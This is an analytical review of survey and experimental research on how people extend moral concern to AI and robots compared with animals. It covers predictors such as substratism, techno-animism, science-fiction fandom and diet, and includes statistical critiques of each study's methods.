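Respondents answered about 60 questions on AI before the first one on animals. They had already considered whether it is wrong to torture sentient robots, whether AIs deserve legal rights and how people might treat AIs in a future world. Someone who had just said that sentient AIs belong in the moral circle might have felt inconsistent leaving out animals, which would strengthen the correlation. Others may have rated animals higher because animals seemed obviously deserving after so many questions about machines. That could widen the average gap between animals and AI without strengthening the correlation.

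Everyone answered the AI questions before the animal questions, so the animal questions did not influence the AI answers. But the researchers could easily have tested their idea that thinking about animals makes people care more about AI by having a random half of respondents rate animals first. If the idea is right, that half should show more concern for AI than the other half.

Scoring "No opinion" as 4, the midpoint of the seven-point scale, probably weakens the correlation slightly. Suppose that concern for animals and AI correlates at .30 among people with opinions about both, and that another 17% have no opinion about AI but vary as much as everyone else in their concern for animals. If the average AI score is also about 4, giving all of them a 4 reduces the correlation to

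$$r = .30 \times \sqrt{1-.17} \approx .27$$

The average on the index for the treatment of sentient AIs was indeed close to 4, at 3.98 in 2024. On statements with high agreement, the same scoring can instead strengthen a correlation. For example, 82% agreed in 2021 that sentient AIs deserve protection from people who enjoy inflicting pain on them. On such statements, a person with no opinion about either AI or animals would score below average on both, as if they cared little about either. But only about 4% had no opinion about animals, so this effect must be small.

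Pauketat and colleagues assigned these people the midpoint because excluding them would have reduced the sample and could have biased it. That is reasonable, but having no opinion is different from being undecided between two views. Repeating the analysis without them would show whether the choice affects the correlations.

### Who shows more concern for AI

The researchers used regression to identify what predicted concern for AI, entering demographics first and psychological tendencies second. In 2021, a vegan diet and frequent exposure to stories and information about AI were notable predictors. Age and gender also predicted concern consistently, while religiosity, politics, education, income, region and ethnicity predicted only some outcomes.

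Exposure predicted five of the six measures of moral consideration and seven of the nine forecasts about AI. Owning a robotic or AI device, such as a robot vacuum cleaner, predicted none of them. Pauketat and colleagues infer that stories and information may shape opinion more than ownership does.

This contrast is less clear than it seems. The exposure measure averages two questions, one about how often people read or watch material about AI and the other apparently about how often they interact with AI devices. If so, half of the measure meant to represent stories is contact with devices. The first question also covers news, product descriptions and academic papers as well as fiction. Ownership is recorded only as yes or no, so someone who talks to a device every day counts the same as someone who owns one but never uses it. People who already find AI interesting or sympathetic may also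 seek out stories about it, so the stories need not have changed their views.

The 2024 comparison of panels allows a rough estimate of how strongly some of these traits predict concern. In *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026) calculated how much of the difference in attitudes between the two panels came from each trait. That amount is the panels' difference in that trait multiplied by the trait's slope, so dividing it by the trait difference gives the slope.

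Take politics, which respondents rated from 1 (very liberal) to 5 (very conservative). The Ipsos sample averaged 3.14 and the Prolific sample 2.83. The Ipsos sample also scored 0.19 points higher on the index for the treatment of sentient AIs, and politics contributed −26.8% of this gap:

$$\text{slope} \approx \frac{-0.268 \times 0.19}{3.14-2.83} \approx -0.16$$

Each step toward the conservative end went with a score about 0.16 points lower on a seven-point scale, holding other traits equal. Very conservative people would score about 0.7 points below very liberal ones. The slope for policies that protect sentient AI was similar, at about −0.15. But politics had almost no relation to moral concern for specific kinds of AI (about 0.02 per step). Liberals may therefore be more willing to endorse rights and protections without feeling more concern for the AIs. The estimates are averages of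 the two panels and have no margins of error, so they show only the approximate size of the differences.

The same method gives an increase of nearly 0.2 points on the treatment index for each step up in exposure to AI. People with more exposure were also less cautious about sentient AI. Older people showed less concern for AI, and so did people with higher incomes when the questions were about treatment and policy.

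Politics also predicts what people expect to happen to AIs. *World-Making for a Future with Sentient AI* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2025) pooled the 2,401 respondents from 2021 and 2023 and analysed six forecasts about a world in which sentient AI is widespread. Political orientation was related to all six, as were attributing mind to AI and a tendency to see human qualities in nonhuman things. These forecasts don't measure concern, though, because someone who expects people to exploit AIs for their labour may find this outrageous or see nothing wrong with it.

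### Does veganism show that concern spreads?

Pauketat and colleagues interpret the positive correlations as possible evidence of moral spillover, the transfer of moral concern from one kind of being to another. They cite the result for vegans in support. Vegans often feel obligations toward animals, but a vegan diet doesn't require concern for AI, so if vegans care more about AI, their concern for animals may have spread to it.

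This evidence has an advantage over the correlations because diet is not an agree-disagree question, and a habit of agreeing is unlikely to make someone report being vegan. Respondents also gave their diet at the end of the survey, so the question could not have influenced their answers about AI.

The vegans' averages are unstable because the samples include so few vegans. In the 2024 Ipsos sample, 0.5% of respondents were vegan, which is five or six people out of 1,099. If the share was similar in 2021, the first wave had about six. If one of them moved from "No opinion" to "Strongly agree" on a statement, the vegans' average would rise by half a point on the seven-point scale. Weighting makes this worse because a vegan from an under-represented group can count for more than another vegan.

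With so few people, only a very large difference can reach statistical significance. The standard error of the gap between a small group and a much larger one is roughly the standard deviation divided by the square root of the small group's size, and a gap must be about 1.96 standard errors to pass the usual 5% threshold:

$$\frac{1.96}{\sqrt{6}} \approx 0.80 \text{ standard deviations}$$

If vegans really cared more about AI by 0.4 standard deviations, a moderate difference, a survey with six vegans would detect this only about one time in six. Whenever it did, the estimated difference would be at least twice the true one. A significant result for vegans could therefore reflect a real difference much smaller than the estimate, or chance.

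Even combined, the three main Ipsos samples would contain only 17 or 18 vegans if 0.5% of respondents were vegan. Grouping vegans with vegetarians and pescatarians would be more useful, since together they made up 6% of the 2024 sample, about 66 people. The researchers could also recruit vegans deliberately, as Amiot and Bastian did by finding some participants through animal organisations.

A larger sample would still not show that concern for animals leads to concern for AI, or the reverse. Some vegans may believe that any being capable of suffering deserves moral concern, and apply that principle to both animals and sentient AI. People willing to give up animal products may also be more open to unusual moral ideas, and some may hear about both causes from the same advocates.

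The survey measures concern for animals directly through the statements about the moral circle and animal welfare, which all respondents answered. A regression that included this measure would test whether concern for animals still predicts concern for AI among people of the same age, politics and exposure to AI. To show that one causes the other, researchers would have to change people's concern for animals and see whether their concern for AI changes too, as some later experiments have tried to do.

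## A survey of sixteen psychological predictors of concern for AI

The AIMS survey measured only a few psychological tendencies. In a smaller survey, Pauketat and Anthis tested sixteen possible predictors of concern for AI, many borrowed from research on how people treat animals and other human groups. Science-fiction fans showed more concern, as did people who believe technology can have a spirit. Social dominance orientation, which predicts speciesism fairly well, barely predicted concern for AI.

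These are early results from a small sample. Pauketat and Anthis recruited 300 Americans through Prolific and analysed the 283 who passed an attention check. They were 34 years old on average and fairly liberal (2.96 on a scale from 1, very liberal, to 7, very conservative). The survey asked about AIs as they were in 2021, before ChatGPT, when the average respondent came across robots or AIs only a few times a year, in person or in the media. The researchers defined AIs broadly, from robots to virtual copies of human brains, so respondents could answer differently just because they pictured different kinds of AI.

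### Six steps of regression

One of the main outcomes was moral exclusion of AI. Respondents rated three statements, such as "I believe that considerations of fairness apply to artificial beings too", from 1 to 7. The researchers reversed the scores, so higher numbers mean less concern. The average was 5.00.

Pauketat and Anthis used hierarchical regression, adding the predictors in six steps. They put demographics first and feelings about AI last because they assumed that attitudes to AI build on more general traits and beliefs. The table shows how much explained variance each step added, in percentage points, for three outcomes. "Future minds" is how much thinking and feeling respondents expected future AIs to have, and "moral circle" is the total score for 12 entities, including robots and AIs.

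| Step | Predictors added | Moral exclusion | Future minds | Moral circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Demographics, including politics, diet and contact with AI | 13 | 10 | 3 |
| 2 | Planning for the future, abstract thinking | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | Social dominance orientation, science-fiction fandom | 11 | 8 | 0 |
| 4 | Human-centred norms among friends and family, anthropomorphism, global citizenship, openness to experience, techno-animism | 21 | 12 | 5 |
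| 5 | Liking for technology, substratism, perceived overlap between humans and AIs, threat to jobs or safety, threat to human identity | 20 | 12 | 4 |
| 6 | Positive emotions, negative emotions | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| | Full model | 70 | 44 | 17 |

The full model contains 30 terms, because the demographics alone take up 14. With so many terms, a regression explains some variance by luck. Adjusted *R*² corrects for this, where *n* is the number of people (282, since one had missing data) and *k* is the number of terms:

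$$R^2_{\text{adj}} = 1-(1-R^2)\,\frac{n-1}{n-k-1}$$

The correction lowers the figure for moral exclusion from 70% to 66% and the figure for the moral circle from 17% to 7%. The sixteen predictors therefore explain attitudes to AI much better than they explain how widely people care in general.

The next table lists standardised coefficients for some of the predictors. A negative number in the first column means that people with more of the trait excluded AIs less.

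| Predictor | Moral exclusion | Future minds | Moral circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substratism | .48 | −.30 | −.18 |
| Techno-animism | −.38 | .28 | .02 |
| Science-fiction fandom | −.36 | .30 | .07 |
| Positive emotions | −.29 | .19 | .08 |
| Global citizenship | −.16 | .16 | .23 |
| Human-centred norms | .15 | −.03 | −.09 |
| Anthropomorphism | −.07 | .08 | .07 |
| Social dominance orientation | .02 | −.10 | −.02 |
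| Abstract thinking | .00 | −.01 | .19 |

It would be a mistake to rank the predictors by these numbers. Each coefficient comes from the step at which the predictor first entered the model, so it controls for earlier predictors but not later ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that fandom correlates −.36 with exclusion, techno-animism correlates −.45 with it, and the two correlate .40 with each other. Fandom would get a coefficient of −.36 if it entered first, but with both in the model it would get

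$$\frac{-.36-(.40)(-.45)}{1-.40^2} \approx -.21$$

The real coefficient for fandom could shrink in the same way. The −.29 for positive emotions is already adjusted for the other predictors in the model.

### Substratism and the outcome overlap

Substratism, the bias against minds not made of biological material, has the largest but least informative coefficient. One of the six items on the substratism scale reads "Morally, artificial beings always count for less than humans." People who agree with that will be reluctant to say that fairness applies to artificial beings, so the regression partly uses an opinion to predict itself. Piazza's complaint that the Speciesism Scale overlaps with the behaviour it should explain applies even more strongly here.

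The published statistics show how much of the 70% depends on this overlap. The variance that only one predictor can explain is its squared *t*-statistic times the unexplained share of the variance, divided by the residual degrees of freedom. For substratism at step 5, this gives

$$\frac{10.10^2 \times (1-.64)}{253} \approx .145$$

Nearly 15 of the 20 percentage points at that step therefore came from substratism alone.

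A tendency to agree with statements cannot explain the link between substratism and lower concern for AI. Agreeing with an item counted as bias on five of the six substratism items but as concern on all three fairness items, so this tendency would have made the link look weaker than it is.

Positive emotions raise a similar problem. The researchers averaged ratings of respect, admiration, compassion, awe and excitement. Someone can be excited about AI without caring what happens to it, but a person who feels compassion for AIs has probably already decided that they matter.

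The 2021 AIMS survey, which measured substratism with two items, also linked lower substratism to more concern for AI. One of those items was the one about counting for less, so Pauketat and colleagues repeated both the finding and the overlap. The eight-item scale in *Substratism* came later.

### Techno-animism

Techno-animism is the belief that technological objects can have a spirit or life force. Researchers had associated it mainly with Japan and Shinto, and Pauketat and Anthis knew of no earlier study that measured it in adults. They wrote four items and kept three, including "The boundaries between humanity, nature, and technology are vague and interchangeable." That item is so abstract that a person could agree with it without believing in spirits.

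The AIMS survey used more direct wording, such as "Artificial beings contain a spirit", and again found that techno-animists cared more about AI. Techno-animism was also a stronger and more consistent predictor than anthropomorphism, the tendency to see human qualities in nonhuman things. This comparison was slightly unfair in the smaller survey, because the anthropomorphism scale included questions about animals, such as whether a cheetah has emotions. But techno-animism was still the stronger predictor in the AIMS survey, where all four anthropomorphism items were about technology.

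Question format may explain some of techno-animism's lead as a predictor of concern for AI. Respondents agreed or disagreed with statements in the techno-animism items and in most of the AIMS measures of concern, and agreeing raised their scores on both. For the anthropomorphism items, they instead rated "to what extent" something was true. A habit of agreeing with statements would therefore strengthen techno-animism's link with concern more than anthropomorphism's. Pauketat and colleagues later analysed six forecasts about the treatment of sentient AIs, which respondents did not answer on an agreement scale. Anthropomorphism predicted all six, and techno-animism predicted five.

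In the nearest independent test, *Religion-related Values Differently Influence Moral Attitude for Robots*, Ikari, Sato and colleagues (2023) showed 1,802 Americans and 1,979 Japanese people pictures of humanoid robots, then asked them to judge 13 scenes in which someone mistreats a robot, for example by firing a pellet gun at it. Animism was associated with stronger disapproval in Japan (β = .19) but slightly weaker disapproval in the United States (−.06).

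This does not refute the American results on techno-animism, because Ikari and colleagues measured animism in general and combined it with anthropomorphism. One of their items was about whether handmade objects acquire part of their maker's soul. An American may believe this about a quilt but not about a robot. Still, the finding suggests that the useful predictor is a belief about AI in particular. Techno-animism would then be more like an early stage of concern for AI than a general worldview.

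Japanese respondents disapproved of the mistreatment more than Americans did, by about half a standard deviation. The two groups had nearly the same average animism, so different levels of it can't explain the gap. Among Americans, those who believed more strongly that humans are the most important beings disapproved less (β = −.22). This belief resembles the belief in human supremacy that researchers have linked to attitudes toward animals, so it may predict both kinds of concern. However, people can also object to shooting at a robot because it belongs to somebody.

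### Science fiction

Pauketat and Anthis measured how strongly people identified as science-fiction fans, with items such as "I am glad to be a sci-fi fan." Fandom accounted for nearly all of the 11 percentage points that step 3 added for moral exclusion. The first step had already controlled for how often people interacted with AIs or read and watched material about them, so fans' greater concern does not seem to come only from more exposure. But the researchers measured exposure with just two questions, and fans may differ in what they read and watch as well as how much.

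*Aliens, Technology and Freedom* (Hughes, 1995) found the same link in a 1992 postal survey of 278 people, about half of them connected with environmental groups and half with medical ethics. Respondents reported whether they read or watched science fiction, and whether they watched *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, a series in which an android successfully claims human rights before a military tribunal. People who consumed more science fiction were more likely to support human rights for a harmless computer that thinks like a person (*r* = .41). They were also slightly more supportive of animal rights (*r* = .14).

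With demographics and other attitudes controlled, the two links were much closer in size (β = .30 for computers and .25 for animals). Attitudes to technology explain most of the change, because science-fiction fans were keener on technology and people keen on technology tended to oppose animal rights (−.47).

Support for computer rights and support for animal rights were unrelated in this sample (−.04), which seems to contradict the positive correlation in the AIMS survey. But people who were more enthusiastic about technology tended to support computer rights more (.30) and animal rights less. Holding this enthusiasm constant raises the correlation to about .12, still close to zero. Because the sample included many environmental activists, distrust of technology may have hidden a weak link between the two kinds of concern.

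As with exposure to AI in the AIMS survey, these links do not show that stories change people's minds. Hughes thought reading habits and attitudes probably influence each other.

### Why social dominance mattered so little

Pauketat and Anthis expected people with a stronger social dominance orientation to exclude AIs more. The coefficient was .02, with a 95% range of about −.12 to .17, so a strong effect is unlikely but a weak one is possible. Controlling for substratism cannot have reduced this estimate, because substratism entered the model two steps later. Controlling for politics may have reduced it somewhat, since politics entered earlier.

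The simple correlation between social dominance and substratism, which avoids that problem, was only .16. In the third study by Caviola and colleagues, social dominance correlated .42 with speciesism. Social dominance therefore shared 18% of its variance with speciesism, compared with less than 3% with substratism. The comparison is reasonably fair because the substratism items follow the Speciesism Scale closely, in places just replacing "animals" with "artificial beings". With samples of 242 and 283, chance would rarely produce so large a difference.

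The researchers suggest that bias against AI may be psychologically separate from a preference for hierarchy. They also point out that their respondents had little preference for hierarchy, averaging 2.26 out of 7. If nearly everyone scores low, a predictor has little room to show its effect. Statisticians can estimate how much a narrow range of scores weakens a correlation. If ρ is the correlation in a more varied population, and *k* is the standard deviation in the narrow sample divided by the standard deviation in that population, the narrow sample will have a correlation of

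$$r = \frac{\rho k}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2+\rho^2k^2}}$$

For a correlation of .42 to fall to .16, *k* would have to be about .35. The standard deviation in this sample was 1.27, so the more varied population would need one of about 3.6. That is impossible on a scale from 1 to 7, where the standard deviation reaches its maximum of about 3 when half the people are at each end.

A narrow range of scores therefore can't be the whole explanation, at least if the effect of social dominance is the same all along the scale. But perhaps only people who strongly favour hierarchy look down on AIs more than others do. If the scores followed a bell curve, only about 24 of the 283 respondents would be above the midpoint, too few to reveal such a pattern.

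I find it more plausible that hierarchy matters less for AI because so many people already rank AIs below humans.

Pauketat and colleagues report that 80% of AIMS survey respondents with an opinion agreed that AIs should be subservient to humans. Many of these respondents must dislike hierarchy among people, so agreement is weak evidence that a person favors hierarchy in general. Opinions are more divided on whether animals may be used in circuses or experiments.

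Social dominance could also make people either more or less favorable toward AI. *Cognitive impairment and danger to humanity, or personal assistant and learning tool?*, a study of attitudes to ChatGPT, suggests that people who like hierarchy might reject the tool because it could reduce inequality, or welcome it for their own gain. *We, Them, and It*, an experiment on sharing money with humans and AI, raises the possibility that social dominance affects only how people behave toward other people.

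The AIMS survey did not measure social dominance, so it cannot answer this question. To answer it, researchers would need to recruit more people who favour hierarchy and ask the same respondents about both animals and AI.

### Robots, chickens and apple trees

Pauketat and Anthis also ran a factor analysis on 38 items about concern and minds. They tried one to six factors, and six fitted best, though still not very well. The table gives loadings for some of the beings that respondents placed in their moral circles. A loading measures how closely an item follows a factor. The first factor consists of people and animals. The researchers call the second "novel expansion", and the third consists mostly of items about fairness, rights and policies for AI.

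| Being | People and animals | Novel expansion | Fairness and rights for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person of a different religion | .78 | −.05 | −.04 |
| Refugee | .68 | .00 | .02 |
| Chimpanzee | .57 | .26 | .09 |
| Chicken | .49 | .28 | .02 |
| Apple tree | .28 | .46 | −.06 |
| Robot | .13 | .35 | .37 |
| AI | .16 | .37 | .39 |

People who placed refugees near the center of their moral circle tended to place chimpanzees and chickens there too. Their placement of robots and AIs followed a different pattern, related partly to their placement of apple trees and partly to their opinions about AI rights.

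The loadings also allow a rough estimate of how closely two answers go together. If the six factors are unrelated, the correlation between two items is about the sum of the products of their loadings on each factor:

$$r_{ij} \approx \sum_{f=1}^{6}\lambda_{if}\,\lambda_{jf}$$

This gives about .32 for chickens and refugees and .19 for chickens and robots. The researchers allowed the factors to correlate, so the true figures are probably somewhat higher. In this sample, concern for animals is therefore linked to concern for AI, but less closely than to concern for human outsiders.

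This factor is weak evidence that people see robots as objects, like trees. Only three items define it, and items that most people rate low can group together for that reason alone. Robots and AIs may also share a factor with the items on AI rights only because all of them mention AI.

Beliefs about the emotions of current AIs and of future AIs formed separate factors in the analysis, while beliefs about their thinking ability formed a single factor. On average, respondents rated current AIs 36 out of 100 for mind and future AIs 55. If a survey doesn't specify which AIs it means, respondents could therefore give quite different answers depending on whether they imagine current or future ones.

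Pauketat and Anthis treated mind perception as an outcome rather than one of their sixteen predictors, but it would probably have been one of the best predictors. People who expected future AIs to have more of a mind excluded AIs less from moral concern (*r* = −.58). *Who Wants to Grant Robots Rights?* (De Graaf, Hindriks and Hindriks, 2022) likewise found that the willingness of 439 online respondents to grant robots rights depended on how much they believed robots can think and feel, or will in the future. Perceived feelings are also associated with lower speciesism, so mind perception is a better candidate than social dominance for predicting concern for both animals and AI.

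### Diet and donations

People gave away an average of 29 cents of their two-dollar bonus, and diet was the strongest predictor of how much they gave. Those who restricted animal products gave more, but most donations went to Mercy For Animals and the World Wildlife Fund, so this finding is mainly about animals. People who gave more also excluded AIs slightly less (*r* = −.15). Pauketat and Anthis suggest that concern may generalise from animals to AI or the reverse, but donations and exclusion of AIs shared only about 2% of their variance.

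Diet had no significant relation to moral exclusion of AI. People with dietary restrictions scored 0.18 points lower than meat-eaters on the seven-point scale, with a 95% range from 0.69 lower to 0.32 higher. This contrasts with the AIMS result for vegans, though neither estimate is precise. The coefficients imply that only about one in six respondents had a restricted diet, and the researchers combined all such diets into one group. They could easily have missed a moderate difference between vegans and meat-eaters.

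### Younger and older generations

The researchers also compared four generations, although they had not registered this analysis in advance. The table gives average scores, with the number of people in brackets. For the question about feelings, people answered whether future AIs' feelings are worth the same as human feelings, on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 7 (definitely).

| Measure | Generation Z, 18–25 (81) | Millennials, 26–41 (131) | Generation X, 42–57 (49) | Boomers, 58–76 (22) |
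|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral exclusion of AI (1–7) | 4.85 | 4.78 | 5.52 | 5.68 |
| Worth of future AIs' feelings (1–7) | 3.61 | 3.31 | 2.54 | 1.84 |
| Willingness to campaign for AI rights (1–7) | 2.96 | 2.83 | 2.21 | 1.67 |
| Support for pro-AI policies (1–5) | 2.68 | 2.63 | 2.20 | 1.81 |
| Size of moral circle (0–36) | 17.65 | 17.08 | 17.90 | 15.86 |
| Donation (dollars) | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.30 |

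On most questions about AI, the two younger generations resembled each other and showed more concern than the two older ones. The AIMS survey, which had a far more representative sample, also found less concern among older people. But the comparison of generations had no controls. In the regression, which controlled for politics, income and contact with AI, the link between age and moral exclusion was weak (β = .12) and not statistically significant. Some of the gap between generations may therefore reflect differences in those factors rather than age or generation.

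Generations did not differ significantly in donations or in the size of their moral circles, and Pauketat and Anthis suggest that these aspects of concern may be universal. The sample included 22 Boomers, too few to support that conclusion. Boomers' moral circles averaged 1.8 points smaller than Generation Z's, more than a third of a standard deviation, and a larger sample might well have shown a significant difference.

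## The substratism scale: is bias against AI like other prejudices?

Substratism had the largest coefficient in the survey of sixteen predictors, but Pauketat and Anthis measured it with items adapted from a scale about animals. In 2026, Ladak, Pauketat, Anthis, Loughnan and Wilks published a scale designed for AI in *Computers in Human Behavior*. Their article, *Substratism*, reports five preregistered studies with 2,129 participants. This account relies on the preprint's abstract, which summarises the results but doesn't give the size of any correlation.

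In the first study, the researchers cut a large pool of items to eight. A single factor explained the answers best, whereas the items about animals had split into two factors, speciesism and views on food. Two more studies confirmed the single factor in new samples.

Substratism correlated with how threatened people felt by AI and how much they interacted with it. Feeling threatened could make people devalue AIs, but people who already think little of AIs may also be quicker to see them as dangerous and less interested in using them.

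In the last two studies, people's scores predicted how strongly they favored humans and animals over AIs in moral dilemmas and donations. Someone who only wants humans to come first has no reason to favor animals over AIs, so the scale seems to measure more than a belief in human supremacy. Scores also predicted whether people chose to learn about an AI rights charity and its petition. Reading about a petition takes little effort, but a habit of agreeing with survey statements is unlikely to explain this link because people were making a choice, not rating another statement.

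### Why the weak link with other prejudices matters

Substratism correlated weakly or not at all with other prejudices and their underlying causes. Pauketat and Anthis similarly found a very weak link between substratism and social dominance orientation. Speciesism, by contrast, is related to sexism, racism and social dominance orientation, though its links with prejudice look weaker in larger samples.

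The weak correlations between bias against AI and other prejudices suggest that it isn't safe to assume people with little prejudice against humans or animals will care more about AI. They usually would if bias against AI came from a general tendency to look down on outsiders. Someone who opposes both racism and factory farming may be as dismissive of AIs as anyone else, and a campaign that reduces racism may leave attitudes to AI unchanged.

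None of this shows that low regard for AI is justified, because a bias can be unfair without correlating with other biases. Homophobia, for example, was only weakly related to speciesism, but that doesn't justify either bias.

Ladak and colleagues found that substratism varies widely between people, which leaves plenty for other traits to predict. This counts against one possible explanation of why substratism differs from other prejudices, which is that a preference for hierarchy cannot predict it because almost everyone already ranks AIs below humans.

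The scores may also partly reflect a factual belief about whether artificial beings can feel. One of the earlier items stated that artificial beings always count for less than humans. A person might agree simply because they think artificial beings feel nothing, and there is no obvious reason why racists would think this more often than other people. Such doubt matters less for familiar mammals such as chimpanzees, which most people believe can suffer.

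### Devaluing AIs or doubting that they feel

Low concern for AI can have two different sources. Suppose two people would both rescue a dog before a robot. One thinks a machine matters less whatever it feels. The other would give the robot's pain full weight but doesn't believe it has any. Good evidence of robot pain might change the second person's mind but would not change the first's.

*Anti-Robot Speciesism* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2025) showed 201 people a photograph of a woman working in a health shop. Half read that she was human, and half read that she was a robot from the near future, "completely indistinguishable from humans in every way". On a scale from 0 to 10, participants rated the human 7.01 and the robot 1.72 for qualities such as consciousness, empathy and a soul. Statistically, the belief that the robot was not a living organism accounted for much of this difference.

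De Freitas and colleagues see this as speciesism against robots. But someone who believes that only living things can be conscious, which is a position in the philosophy of mind, may be wrong about robots without being biased against them. The description also left room for doubt about whether the robots were conscious, since it went on to explain that they looked, moved, talked and worked like humans, and a machine could do all that without feeling anything. For the same reason, low concern for AIs "indistinguishable from humans", which *Substratism* takes as its starting point, could come from either bias or doubt that the AIs are conscious.

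### Caviola's evidence on digital minds

*Public Skepticism about AI Consciousness*, by Ladak and Caviola, reports one main and four supplementary experiments with 3,455 participants in total. Caviola describes the main experiment in *A Future with Digital Minds?*, a PRISM podcast interview. More than 1,000 Americans imagined living in 2100 and meeting a warm, slightly shy colleague called Emma on a video call, then learning that she was an AI. They rated from 0 to 100 how far they believed she had real feelings, and did the same for ChatGPT, an ant, a chimpanzee and a human.

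The human scored close to 100 and the chimpanzee a little less. Caviola recalls that the ant scored about 45 and ChatGPT about 10. Each participant read one of six versions of the story, most of which added a detail to the previous one.

| Version of the story | Average rating of Emma's feelings |
|---|---|
| Emma looks and behaves like a human | Slightly above ChatGPT |
| All experts also agree that she has real feelings | Higher, but well below the ant |
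| The participant has also known her for a year and feels close to her | Slightly higher again |
| She is also an exact digital copy of a human brain | Just below the ant |
| She also has a lifelike robotic body | Level with the ant |
| She is a childhood friend whose neurons surgeons replaced with chips one by one | Above the ant, but far below the chimpanzee |

People evidently doubt that even a perfect copy of a human brain would feel as a human does. The extent of this doubt supports the idea that doubt limits concern for AI, but it doesn't prove it directly, because the ratings measure what people think Emma feels, not how much they think Emma matters.

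The order of the details also affects how much each one seems to contribute. Participants who read about the brain copy had already read that all experts agreed, so the copy might have made more difference on its own. In the last version, Emma had once been human, had grown up with the participant and still had her biological body, and any of these changes could have raised her rating.

Comparing Emma with an ant also makes people sound more dismissive than they were. If the ant scored about 45, the digital copy with a robotic body did too, and 45 is nearly half the scale. But 45 was not a typical answer. Caviola stresses that many participants gave very low ratings and many gave high ones, and he worries that society could become divided over the question. He also warns that people are bad at predicting how they will feel about technology that does not exist yet. Their views could shift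 quickly once they form real bonds with AIs.

People can also doubt robots' mental abilities when doing so is convenient. De Freitas and colleagues told 519 people about robots mentally and physically indistinguishable from humans. Some also read that the robots worked in radioactive mines, which eventually killed them. These participants rated the robots' ability to understand harm at 40 out of 100, compared with 47 among those who read nothing about death and 49 among those who read that the robots wore out naturally. The gap in moral concern was larger, with ratings of 35 compared with 51 and 49, respectively.

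The researchers conclude that people deny robots' minds to feel better about exploiting them, much as meat-eaters may play down the minds of animals. On their own figures, though, the lower ratings of the robots' minds account for only about a quarter to a third of the drop in concern:

$$\frac{4.17}{51.14-35.32}\approx .26 \qquad \frac{4.96}{49.49-35.32}\approx .35$$

The robots did work too dangerous for humans, so the rest of the drop may have occurred simply because participants accepted robot deaths in order to save human lives.

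### Concern does not simply follow belief in feelings

Doubt about whether a being has feelings does not seem to fully explain a lack of moral concern for it. *The perceived role of consciousness in moral status attributions*, a study of 1,493 people, found a strong link between perceived consciousness and moral status, but also many exceptions. Participants gave moral status to some beings they considered unconscious and denied it to some they considered conscious.

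Something similar happened when real money was at stake. For *Moral Concern for AI*, Caviola, Carter Allen and Joshua Lewis had 498 Americans play three rounds of a game with GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model. In each round, participants could press a button marked "Harm" to earn an extra five cents. If they pressed it, the AI simulated suffering and begged them to stop. If they didn't press it, the AI thanked them. Most rated its ability to suffer at or near zero, yet on average they chose harm in only 1.4 of the three rounds.

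Participants often explained that they did not want to be the kind of person who does such things. This reason for sparing the AI is not moral concern in the strict sense, because it has nothing to do with the AI's interests. The sums were also small, about eight cents on average, and some participants may have paid just to avoid reading an unpleasant message.

Women and older people were more reluctant to harm the AI, and people with higher scores for selfishness and psychopathy were less reluctant. The result for age is surprising, since older people show less concern for AI in the AIMS survey. Perhaps older participants cared less about five cents, or had a stronger dislike of cruelty, even when they thought it had no victim. The link with selfishness is unsurprising, since selfish people are likely to take the money.

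Experiments that change people's beliefs provide better evidence. In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2025) described a fictional AI assistant called Corion to 256 Americans. Half read that Corion had no senses, moods or emotions, and the other half read that it had all of these and had enjoyed a cool breeze. The second description raised the average rating of Corion's sentience from 6 to 69 out of 100. But scores on two seven-point measures of concern for AIs rose by only about 0.3 and 0.4 points, and the smaller increase was not statistically significant.

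This evidence against the doubt explanation is weaker than it looks, because the questions about concern were about robots and AIs in general. Participants could believe that Corion suffers and still think that the chatbot on their phone does not. To test the explanation properly, the researchers would have had to ask how much Corion matters.

In a separate experiment with 254 people, Pauketat and colleagues described Corion as able to set goals and act independently, without mentioning feelings. Perceived sentience rose by 30 points, about half as much as before, yet concern rose by about 0.5 and 0.6 points. The samples were small, so the difference between the experiments could be due to chance. In two larger experiments that varied both sentience and autonomy, sentience mattered at least as much as autonomy. In the largest, with 1,451 people, concern was clearly lower only when Corion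 had neither capacity. People may therefore give some weight to independence as well as feelings, or they may take independence as a sign of feelings.

### How an experiment could separate bias from doubt

A simple model shows what researchers need to measure. Let *p* be how likely a person thinks it is that an AI feels as much as a human does. Let *w* be the weight they would give those feelings if they were real, where 1 is the weight they give to a human's. If nothing else matters to them, their concern on a scale from 0 to 100 is

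$$\text{concern} = 100 \times p \times w$$

Doubt lowers *p*, while bias against non-biological minds lowers *w*. Researchers could try to remove the doubt by telling participants to assume that the AI feels exactly as a human does, then attribute any remaining gap to bias. The *Humans first* experiments used similar instructions to compare humans with chimpanzees. The invented figures below show how this method could go wrong with AI.

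| Respondent | *p* | *w* | Concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nora, before the instruction | .10 | 1 | 10 |
| Nora, if she accepts it fully | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| Nora, if she half accepts it | .50 | 1 | 50 |
| Omar, who accepts it fully | 1 | .50 | 50 |

If Nora is unbiased but only half accepts the instruction, and Omar fully accepts it but is biased, they give the same answer. A researcher who assumed that both had accepted the instruction would call them both biased.

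Participants probably only half accepted the premise that the AI had feelings. Caviola told PRISM that only about 23% of the public think AI consciousness is possible in principle, and many of the others may be unable to take the premise seriously. When the Emma story included a consensus among experts that she had feelings, her average rating stayed well below the ant's. Participants who were told plainly that Corion had emotions gave an average rating of 69 rather than 100, though some of them may have accepted the description and imagined milder feelings than a human's.

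Researchers should therefore measure *p* after giving the instruction. They could exclude everyone who still doubts the premise, but this might leave mainly people who were already sympathetic to AI. The same problem arises with chimpanzees, but it would be far worse with AI because researchers would have to exclude many more people.

A better test would change beliefs at random and keep everyone in the analysis. De Freitas and colleagues came close when they showed 200 people a video in which a professor argued either that robots could have conscious minds or that they could not. Belief that robots could eventually have such minds averaged 6.4 out of 10 in the first group and 3.0 in the second. Participants then chose whether a one-dollar donation went to a pro-robot organisation or to one described as working to prevent human-like robots, so their choice also depended on whether they wanted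 such robots to exist. The pro-robot organisation was chosen by 50% of the first group and 40% of the second. This difference was not significant, but with about 100 people in each group, the study could reliably detect only a difference of about 20 percentage points or more.

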